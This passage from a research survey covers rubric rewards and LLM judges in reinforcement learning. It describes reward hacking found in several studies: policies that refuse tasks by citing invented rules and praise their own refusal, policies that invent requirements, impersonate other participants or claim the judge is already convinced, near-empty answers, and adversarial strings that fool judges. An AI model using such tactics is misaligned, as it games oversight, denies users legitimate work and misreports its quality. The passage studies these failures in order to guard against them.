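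*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a model from educational testing that treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about one underlying quality. A criterion counts for more if passing it separates good responses from poor ones. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest medical and scientific criteria. The method can also choose which criteria to check, which saves money because the number of requests to the judge otherwise grows with the length of the rubric.

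### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal's group, at the data company Scale AI, did much to establish rubrics as a training reward. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers from public datasets. GPT-4o then wrote a rubric for each medical question, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote one for each scientific question. Both models were shown the reference answers. The group instructed them to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The models wrote 7.5 criteria per question on average.

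One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents and recommends starting with about 150. One essential criterion in the rubric requires the formula behind the 780, and another requires the recommendation of 150. Any mistake in the reference answer would therefore have carried over into the rubric.

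Some reference answers give the rubric writer very little information. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. Immulcifiers don't exist, and the question presumably means emulsifiers. The reference answer says only, in one sentence, that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol, so o3-mini had to devise most of the seven criteria itself. One criterion, weighted 4 out of a possible 5, requires the response to explain how immulcifiers change solubility. A policy trained on this rubric earns more for treating immulcifiers as real, while a response that corrects the spelling gets credit for this criterion only if the judge is lenient.

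The group trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 responses per question. The judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The explicit version used the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall, which weakens one of the main arguments for rubrics, because a single rating gives the developer no separate verdicts to inspect.

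Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric or reference answer, the implicit version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench (health conversations with criteria written by doctors) and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond (a multiple-choice science test). A further experiment, with training and test questions both drawn from HealthBench, shows where the improvement comes from.

| What the judge saw in training | HealthBench score (%) |
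|---|---|
| Question and response only | 23.9 |
| Also the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Also a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8 |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric written without it added 8.1, and a rubric written with it added 12.0, so the rubric contributes something beyond the reference answer. Model-written rubrics did as well as the doctors', which explains why few research groups pay doctors to write them. The choice of model made little difference. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the trained policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, with 31.9% for rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Developers who use GPT-4o to write rubrics could probably switch to an open model with a small loss in quality.

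The HealthBench gains are weaker evidence because gpt-4o-mini also graded the trained policies. A policy that learned to write answers that gpt-4o-mini scores highly would do better on this test even if a doctor would not rate those answers higher. GPQA-Diamond is much less exposed to this problem because it has fixed answers, and the gain there was smaller.

Policies scored 37.2% with or without the pitfalls. The group suggests that this is because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, but inconsistent wording may be another reason. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault (the response does not mention the risks of overcorrection), while the one in the boric acid rubric describes correct behaviour (the response must not make a certain false assumption). Both have a weight of −1, so a program that subtracts a point whenever a pitfall criterion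 is true would penalise responses for avoiding the mistake about boric acid. A judge that reads the whole rubric at once can probably infer the intended meaning, but a developer who applies the formula mechanically may not notice the inconsistency.

Other groups have reused these rubrics widely. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, trained on both datasets. Yazdani's group tested on the science set, and Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an evaluation dataset from it. A published set of rubrics is a shared component, like a published answer key. Two developers can use unrelated judges and still reward the same misconception if it appears in the rubric both judges use.

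### How rubric writing developed in 2026

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. GPT-4o picked the better response in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone.

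Recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) starts from eight sample responses to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model proposes criteria and splits any that more than two of the eight responses satisfy into narrower ones, because such criteria are too broad to separate good responses from better ones. A filter then removes duplicates and any criterion that favours the output of a small Llama model over GPT-4o's. The cycle ends after 15 rejected proposals, when the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

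More criteria help only if they measure different things. Shen's group derived an upper limit on the probability that a rubric ranks two responses wrongly. In the simplest case, where m criteria are equally informative and every two of them have the same correlation ρ, the limit is:

P(wrong ranking) ≤ exp( −m·μ² / (2σ²·[1 + (m − 1)·ρ]) )

Here μ is how much better each criterion does than guessing, and σ is the size of its random error. The m criteria act like m / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, seven criteria count as 2.5 independent ones and twenty count as 3.0, so nearly tripling the rubric adds very little. RRD therefore also uses the correlations between verdicts to adjust the weights, so that overlapping criteria do not dominate the score.

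With the full method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 67.1% to 73.7% on a large set of human preferences. Much of the JudgeBench gain depended on sample responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy was only 62.3%. One likely reason is that many of the questions have a correct answer, which Gemini found more often, so its samples helped the rubric writer choose the right criteria.

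The group then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 chat prompts. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged the responses. The reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods, but each method measured its reward with its own rubrics, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. The gain was much smaller, though still useful, on BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended writing and reasoning. Qwen3-4B improved from 77.9 to 82.8, compared with 78.5 when it was trained with a judge that had no rubric.

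RRD did less well when another group tested it. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with equal weights, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to apply them. Over nine sets of response pairs, it averaged 71.6%, against 71.1% for rubrics that DeepSeek wrote in a single pass. It was much better on JudgeBench's reasoning questions (72.8% against 62.1%) and much worse on safety (76.4% against 86.1%). The equal weights may partly explain the weaker result, since Shen's experiments showed that RRD's adjusted weights helped.

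Yang's group blames unnecessary criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about the capital of Australia has one criterion for answering "Canberra" and two for style. A stylish wrong answer then beats a plain correct one. Their method keeps a proposed criterion only if it passes two tests. In the first, a model writes the best response it can that violates the criterion, then edits it to satisfy the criterion, and a comparison shows whether the edit helped. The second starts from a response that satisfies the criterion and removes the relevant part. This filtering raised the average over the nine sets to 79.2%. In training, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 29.1 to 38.5, compared with 31.9 for single-pass rubrics. The gap between the two methods was under two points for the stronger Qwen3-4B.

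Unlike RRD, the *Open Rubric System* from Jia's group at Alibaba writes no rubric in advance. For each pair of responses, the judge lists how they differ, writes criteria that address those differences, and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to +2. The reward is the weighted average of these scores. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the first response scores +1, −2 and 0 on them, the reward is (5 − 6 + 0)/10 = −0.1, a slight preference for the second response. A fixed document, the meta-rubric, specifies what kinds of criteria the judge should write and how to weight them.

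With Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 as the judge, the system averaged 89.4 on four reward model benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In a fairer comparison, with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model for both, the rubric system averaged 82.6 and the Skywork scalar model 77.6. Seeing the two responses before choosing the criteria helped the judge. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 90.7 with the full method and 86.2 when the judge wrote its criteria from the prompt alone.

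The group also trained an in-house policy twice on the same data, once with a scalar reward model and once with the rubric system. The average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with the scalar model and 71.3 with rubrics. Almost three quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score on another, EQ-Bench, was a point lower with rubrics.

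The two approaches create different kinds of dependence. RRD rubrics are finished before training, so one model can write them, another can apply them, and anyone can read or correct them. In the pairwise system, one judge writes and applies new criteria at every step, and developers who adopt the system share the meta-rubric and probably the judge. Alibaba's team improved the meta-rubric by keeping the edits that made Qwen3-235B agree more often with human preferences. The meta-rubric may therefore suit that judge best, which would help explain why gpt-oss-120b, a strong judge elsewhere, averaged 86.8 in the same system.

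Giving one model several roles is a cheaper way to broaden a rubric. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt five times, as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. One prompt was a request for the history and investment strategy of every company listed on the NASDAQ. An ordinary rubric rewarded responses for attempting the whole list, while the five-role rubric rewarded them for explaining that the request was impractical. A policy trained with the five-role rubrics scored 1.7 points higher on BiGGen Bench than one trained with the best single-role method. However, any mistake GPT-4o makes in all five roles will remain in the rubric.

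### The four jobs of an outside model

An outside model can therefore affect the policy by writing the rubric as well as by judging. It can also train a smaller judge or evaluate the finished policy.

Small judges are attractive because a rubric requires many verdicts. Xie's group used Qwen3-1.7B with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the response satisfies a criterion. With this judge providing the reward in GRPO, a policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score rose only to 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. A probe is built much like a scalar reward model, except that it answers a separate question for each criterion. It also needs labelled examples, so it depends on the source of the labels, just as the judge that Aggarwal's group trained depended on gpt-oss-120b.

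Evaluating a model with the same judge used to train it can hide the judge's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instruction-following prompts with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Gemini's average score for the model on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, which could be chance (p = 0.24). Both the responses and the grader had changed, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the policy had adapted to Gemini, but it does show why a second grader is useful.

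The evaluator can be a different checkpoint from the training judge and still come from the same developer. Yang's group trained with GPT-4.1-mini and evaluated with GPT-4.1. In *Grad2Reward*, the judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct grades the results. For the paper's two Qwen policies, the policy, judge and grader are therefore all Qwen models.

### A count of judges in research papers

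The table shows how far these choices overlap in eight papers from 2025 and 2026, drawn from a much larger literature. Each reports a policy trained with rubric rewards and relies on one named judge for its main result. We left out experiments designed to compare judges, such as those by Plesner's and Liu's groups.

| Paper | Source of the rubrics | Judge in training | Developer of the judge | Public weights |
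|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o and o3-mini | gpt-4o-mini | OpenAI | No |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | No |
| Jia and colleagues | The judge, guided by a meta-rubric | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Alibaba | Yes |
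| Xie and colleagues | o3-mini, through the RaR-Science dataset | Qwen3-1.7B with a probe | Alibaba | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly GPT-4o and o3-mini, through Gunjal's datasets | Frozen copy of the policy | Alibaba (two policies), Meta (one) | Yes |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Human experts | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | No |

The judges vary by checkpoint. Only gpt-oss-120b appears twice and six others appear once, so the concentration index C is 0.25² + 6 × 0.125² = 0.16, and the effective number of judges is 6.4. Grouped by the judge's developer, four papers fall under OpenAI, three under Alibaba (including *Grad2Reward*, where most of the policies are Qwen models) and one under Google. This raises C to 0.5² + 0.375² + 0.125² = 0.41 and lowers the effective number to about 2.5. Aggarwal's group used no rubrics, but its strongest judge was a Qwen model, and adding that group would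 leave C at 0.41.

Eight papers are too few to estimate shares across the whole field. The figure is lower than the 4.2 model families among the released models. This is expected, since most large laboratories judge with their own models and university groups have to use other developers' models. Two models from one developer can have quite different weaknesses, so the count by developer probably overstates how much the judges' weaknesses overlap.

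But counting only judges leaves out much of OpenAI's influence. Its models wrote some or all of the rubrics in five of the eight papers and acted as judges in four. Only two papers, by Jia's group and by Rao and Callison-Burch, used no OpenAI model for either job. DeepSeek appears in the table only as a rubric writer.

The three closed judges all came from their developers' cheaper "mini" and "Flash" lines, not their strongest models, because training requires so many verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch's small run had about 320 training prompts, eight responses to each, five passes over the data and 7.4 criteria per prompt, which makes about 95,000 verdicts. These cost roughly $12 in total with Gemini 3 Flash.

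### Hosted and downloaded judges

Developers who use a hosted judge send responses over the internet to its owner's computers and pay for each request. They can instead download a judge and run it on hardware they control. Both kinds can judge equally well, but they create different risks when many developers use the same judge.

The owner of a hosted judge can change it, simultaneously changing the reward in every training run that uses it. If the new version is stricter with every response, GRPO partly corrects for this by comparing responses within a group. If it rewards different qualities, such as shorter answers, the policy starts learning a new preference partway through training, and the developer may not know why. Some providers offer fixed, dated versions, but they can withdraw these too. Once a version is withdrawn, nobody can repeat the experiment or test the judge to find out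 why a policy acquired a bad habit. Rao and Callison-Burch used the checkpoint gemini-3-flash-preview, whose name marks it as provisional.

Outsiders also can't examine a hosted judge's weights, which rules out some methods. A probe like the one Xie's group trained has to read the model's internal state. *Grad2Reward* needs the weights because it works backwards through the judge's network to calculate how strongly each token of a response influenced the verdict. It then divides the reward among the tokens in proportion. With Llama 3.1 8B as both policy and judge, this raised the score on a set of research questions to 68.9, compared with 65.9 for one reward per response.

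Jia's group rejected hosted judges for a more practical reason: they considered the cost and rate limits prohibitive for large-scale reinforcement learning. The $12 run shows that hosted judges can be affordable for a small experiment, but a laboratory that needs many millions of verdicts has good reason to run its own.

A downloaded judge doesn't change unless the developer using it replaces it. This makes experiments repeatable, but it also preserves mistakes. If researchers find a serious flaw in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can publish a better version but can't correct the copies people already run. The owner of a hosted judge can correct such a flaw for every user at once.

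## Do judges fail under training as scalar reward models do, and do the failures carry over?

Long training against a scalar reward model tends to end in reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 using a proxy model that supplied the reward and a separate "gold" model that stood in for true quality. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Several groups have since run similar tests on LLM judges, and most found that the training judge's scores rose without a matching gain in quality. In one experiment, the gold judge also gave high scores to worthless responses. There were reasons to hope that judges would do better than scalar reward models, since they can reason about a response before scoring it and can be given a rubric of what to check.

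### Judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored responses in the Tülu 3 preference data on a scale of 0 to 9, and these scores became about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then were trained with GRPO, which rewarded predictions close to the gold score.

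The group used these judges to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. In this stage, the gold judge only scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts and supplied none of the reward.

With non-reasoning judges, the policies behaved much as they do with scalar reward models. Most eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold scores peaked and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither it nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented the hacking. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a non-reasoning judge is close to a scalar reward model in practice. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that gave an 8 a probability of 0.75 and a 9 a probability of 0.25 produced a reward of 8.25 without writing a verdict.

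The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to avoid the problem. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when the group read about 100 responses from the Llama policy, it found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for an essay on good habits, for instance, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a passage judging its refusal correct. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against responses that try to manipulate the score. Even after the group added rules aimed at this pattern, gpt-oss-120b gave the refusals high marks.

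The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict any of this. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did falling or low gold scores reveal hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Yes |
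| Qwen3-8B, imitating very short reasoning | 79.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, imitating long reasoning | 89.3 | No |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all, but policies still exploited it. The only judges in the table whose policies kept the gold judge's approval were the two that had imitated its long reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning makes it more effective. But a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses, in which case a policy that exploits the imitator would learn to exploit the gold judge too.

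The same Llama policy also did well with a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The policy has only 8 billion parameters and refuses to write, but it scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1, at 89.2%, and close behind OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%. The benchmark used different prompts from those in training and compared responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. On the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. But another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its responses added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and penalise the rival response for ignoring them.

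This is the most direct evidence that one exploit can work across judges. The first Llama policy, trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, learned a strategy that also worked on two much stronger models. Training would have appeared successful to a developer who checked the results with either of the stronger models. This matters for rubric training, where the groups led by Shen and Fu both used gpt-oss-120b as their judge.

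The evidence is limited, though, because the Qwen policies did not reach the same scores on Arena-Hard and the three judges are related. The training judge learned from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The group chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because GPT-4.1's versions are easier to track. A test with Gemini or Claude would show whether the exploit also works on judges from unrelated developers.

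### Convincing wrong answers

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because correct answers can serve as the gold standard, so no second judge is needed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's results on held-out problems over 150 training steps.

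| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Scalar reward models usually produce some real improvement before the decline, but here no judge produced a clear gain at any point. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the training recipe alone does not explain the flat results with judges. The smaller policy gained too little from correct rewards for the experiment to detect, but it finished that run at 32%, so the judges very probably caused the falls to 9% and 2%.

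The incorrect solutions accepted were mostly fluent. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution.

A larger judge was harder to exploit than a smaller one from the same family, but size did not compensate for differences between families. The Qwen 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later, a rise of 31 points out of a possible 84, or 37%. The Llama 8B judge's acceptance rate rose by 67% of the possible increase, and the OLMo 7B judge's by 85%. The Qwen judge, the most resistant of the three, came from the same model family as the policy, but one comparison is not enough to tell whether that helped.

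*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found the same split between acceptance and accuracy after self-play, in which a policy trains on preferences among its own answers. The share of GSM8K answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Among models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest at first, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but after one round of self-play it accepted 93%, more than either of the others. Its lower initial false positive rate gave no protection. The study reports a weakness shared across judge families and sizes. Wang, who notes that the policies in that study had little room to reason, found large differences between families. Both findings can be right if every judge has the weakness but some have it much more severely.

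Another possible remedy is to give the judge a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second speaker responds to the policy's solution before the judge decides. Extra rounds of debate helped more when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal one, and the critic could easily sway it. Without a critic, the policy learned to impersonate other participants and to claim that the judge was already convinced. This resembles the self-assessment in the Meta and Yale experiment, which suggests that policies repeatedly find this kind of exploit.

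### Near-empty responses

LLM judges can be exploited even when they have a reference answer, which should make exploits harder because the judge only has to compare two answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this serious weakness after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and only announced that a solution would follow. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still marked them as correct, although it had a reference answer for every question.

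They then tested judges on ten responses with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. The table gives the false positive rates on questions from many academic subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten responses (%) | Highest for any one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| Omni-Judge, a specialised verifier | 19.6 | 54.1 |
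| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| general-verifier | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Master-RM 7B, the repaired verifier | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Results were worse on some of the other datasets. Punctuation alone produced false positive rates of up to 35% for GPT-4o, and general-verifier accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 66.8% of MATH benchmark problems. Bigger judges were often more vulnerable. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Showing the judge only the two answers, without the question, helped substantially.

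The group fixed the problem by retraining verifiers on 160,000 existing examples of judged responses plus 20,000 opening sentences from GPT-4o-mini's solutions, all labelled as wrong. The retrained verifiers had false positive rates near zero on the ten test responses, none of which appeared in the added data. The smaller verifier's judgments of ordinary responses also agreed closely with human judgments (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

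Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that failed in the collapsed run, had produced the 160,000 original labels. An earlier verifier trained on those labels alone had an average false positive rate of 0.1% on the multi-subject questions, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, although it accepted up to about 11% of the near-empty responses on another dataset. A student judge therefore doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's flaws. This one had learned from its teacher's verdicts on ordinary responses, where the flaw would seldom show up, whereas the reasoning judges at Meta and Yale had imitated a teacher's full reasoning.

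Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, showed that the weakness is common. They searched automatically for short, natural-looking strings that change a judge's verdict from no to yes, and tested six open judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs, the judge accepted at least one of the strings as a replacement for more than 90% of the wrong responses. This is a worst case, because the set could contain hundreds of strings and one success was enough. The median for a single string was about 30%. Adding the strings to a complete wrong solution, which is closer to what a policy might write, had less effect. The rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

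Adversarial strings found using a small Llama judge also raised the scores given by a 70-billion-parameter scalar reward model, which rates responses from 1 to 5. Among responses that *RewardBench* marks as the worse of two, the strings raised the share scoring 4 or more from 37.7% to 80.9%. The test covered only 100 cases and one scalar model, also built on Llama, but it shows that an exploit can transfer from a judge to a scalar model, at least within one model family. Replacing one with the other may therefore not remove a shared flaw.

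Retraining the judge also worked here. With the original Qwen3-30B judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH problems and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed into false positives. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on the strings they had discovered, none of the 20 runs collapsed. Filtering the responses was less reliable, removing almost all of the problem for Omni-Judge but hardly any of it for Qwen3-30B, which also accepted ordinary phrases.

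Near-empty responses are one of the more fixable failures because a developer can generate examples with little effort and know they are wrong. The same method would be much harder to apply to a fluent solution with one arithmetic error.

### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

Hacking also arises in rubric training when researchers do nothing to provoke it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific rubrics with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy on a separate benchmark. In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the Claude score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the gpt-4o-mini score rose to 72%. In the science run, the Claude score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The scalar experiments showed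 the same pattern of one score rising while the other fell. The decline also shows that some of the exploits the policy learned against gpt-4o-mini did not carry over to Claude.

Yang and colleagues suggest that fixed criteria are part of the cause. If every rubric rewards good organisation, a policy can learn to open every answer with a tidy list and be rewarded for it at every step. To counter this, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. In the science run, ignoring about half the criteria raised the average Claude score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The medical gain was only two points. Hacking continued in both cases, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks hardly changed, so a developer with a good second judge might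 do nearly as well by stopping training early.

A low score from a second judge can mean that the training judge misapplied the rubric, or that the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts, using either gpt-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

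To measure judge error, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit since the previous checkpoint, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If a policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel rejected most of the credit the policy was gaining. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The stronger judge greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. These results are another reason for caution about the HealthBench gains of Gunjal's group, which relied on gpt-4o-mini.

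The two judges made similar kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it never made the required statement, or when it discussed the right topic without the required detail. Each kind made up roughly a third of the cases. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as a general limit of checking text against rubrics. They may be right, but the similarity could also arise because both judges are OpenAI models, or because another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, described the mistakes before the group sorted them. The two judges may also have made these mistakes on different responses.

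To find gaps in the rubrics, the panel compared responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The same three judges reached opposite conclusions, so the rubric must account for much of the difference.

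About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and under 9% went to correctness or to avoiding faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts a good answer should mention. In one *RubricArmor* example, a rubric checked only whether a response named the right capital, so a response that also contained a factual error still earned full reward.

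### How the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum instead. Suppose a rubric for advice about a sick baby has four equally weighted criteria: telling the parent to seek urgent care, listing warning signs, recommending fluids and recommending rest. A response that omits only urgent care scores 0.75. One that includes only urgent care and warning signs is clearly safer but scores 0.5.

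If the rubric instead puts urgent care and warning signs in one group and fluids and rest in another, and gives credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it, both responses earn 0.5. The easy advice then no longer makes up for the missing referral.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the rewards used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

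| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with responses 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. Shorter responses barely helped. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The researchers' full method, which also rewrites each group and lists faults that cancel that group's credit, did slightly better, but so did asking the judge for a single rating based on the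 whole rubric. Gunjal's group had also found that a single rating worked better than a sum.

So the way criteria add up is part of the cause, but even the best of these rewards left the policy far below its starting point on appropriateness. Another cause may be that rubrics omit important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. The judge probably contributed as well. After training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed responses on nearly half of the doctors' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, up from about a quarter before. Changing the judge that graded the results hardly altered the ranking of methods, but the researchers did not train a policy with a stronger judge, so their results can't show how much that would have helped.

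The harm also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, on a smaller set of prompts, and rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, the conclusion depended heavily on the judge. Without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in about 90% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in about 1%. A second judge is a useful check, but the choice of which judge to treat as the gold standard can determine the result.

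### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

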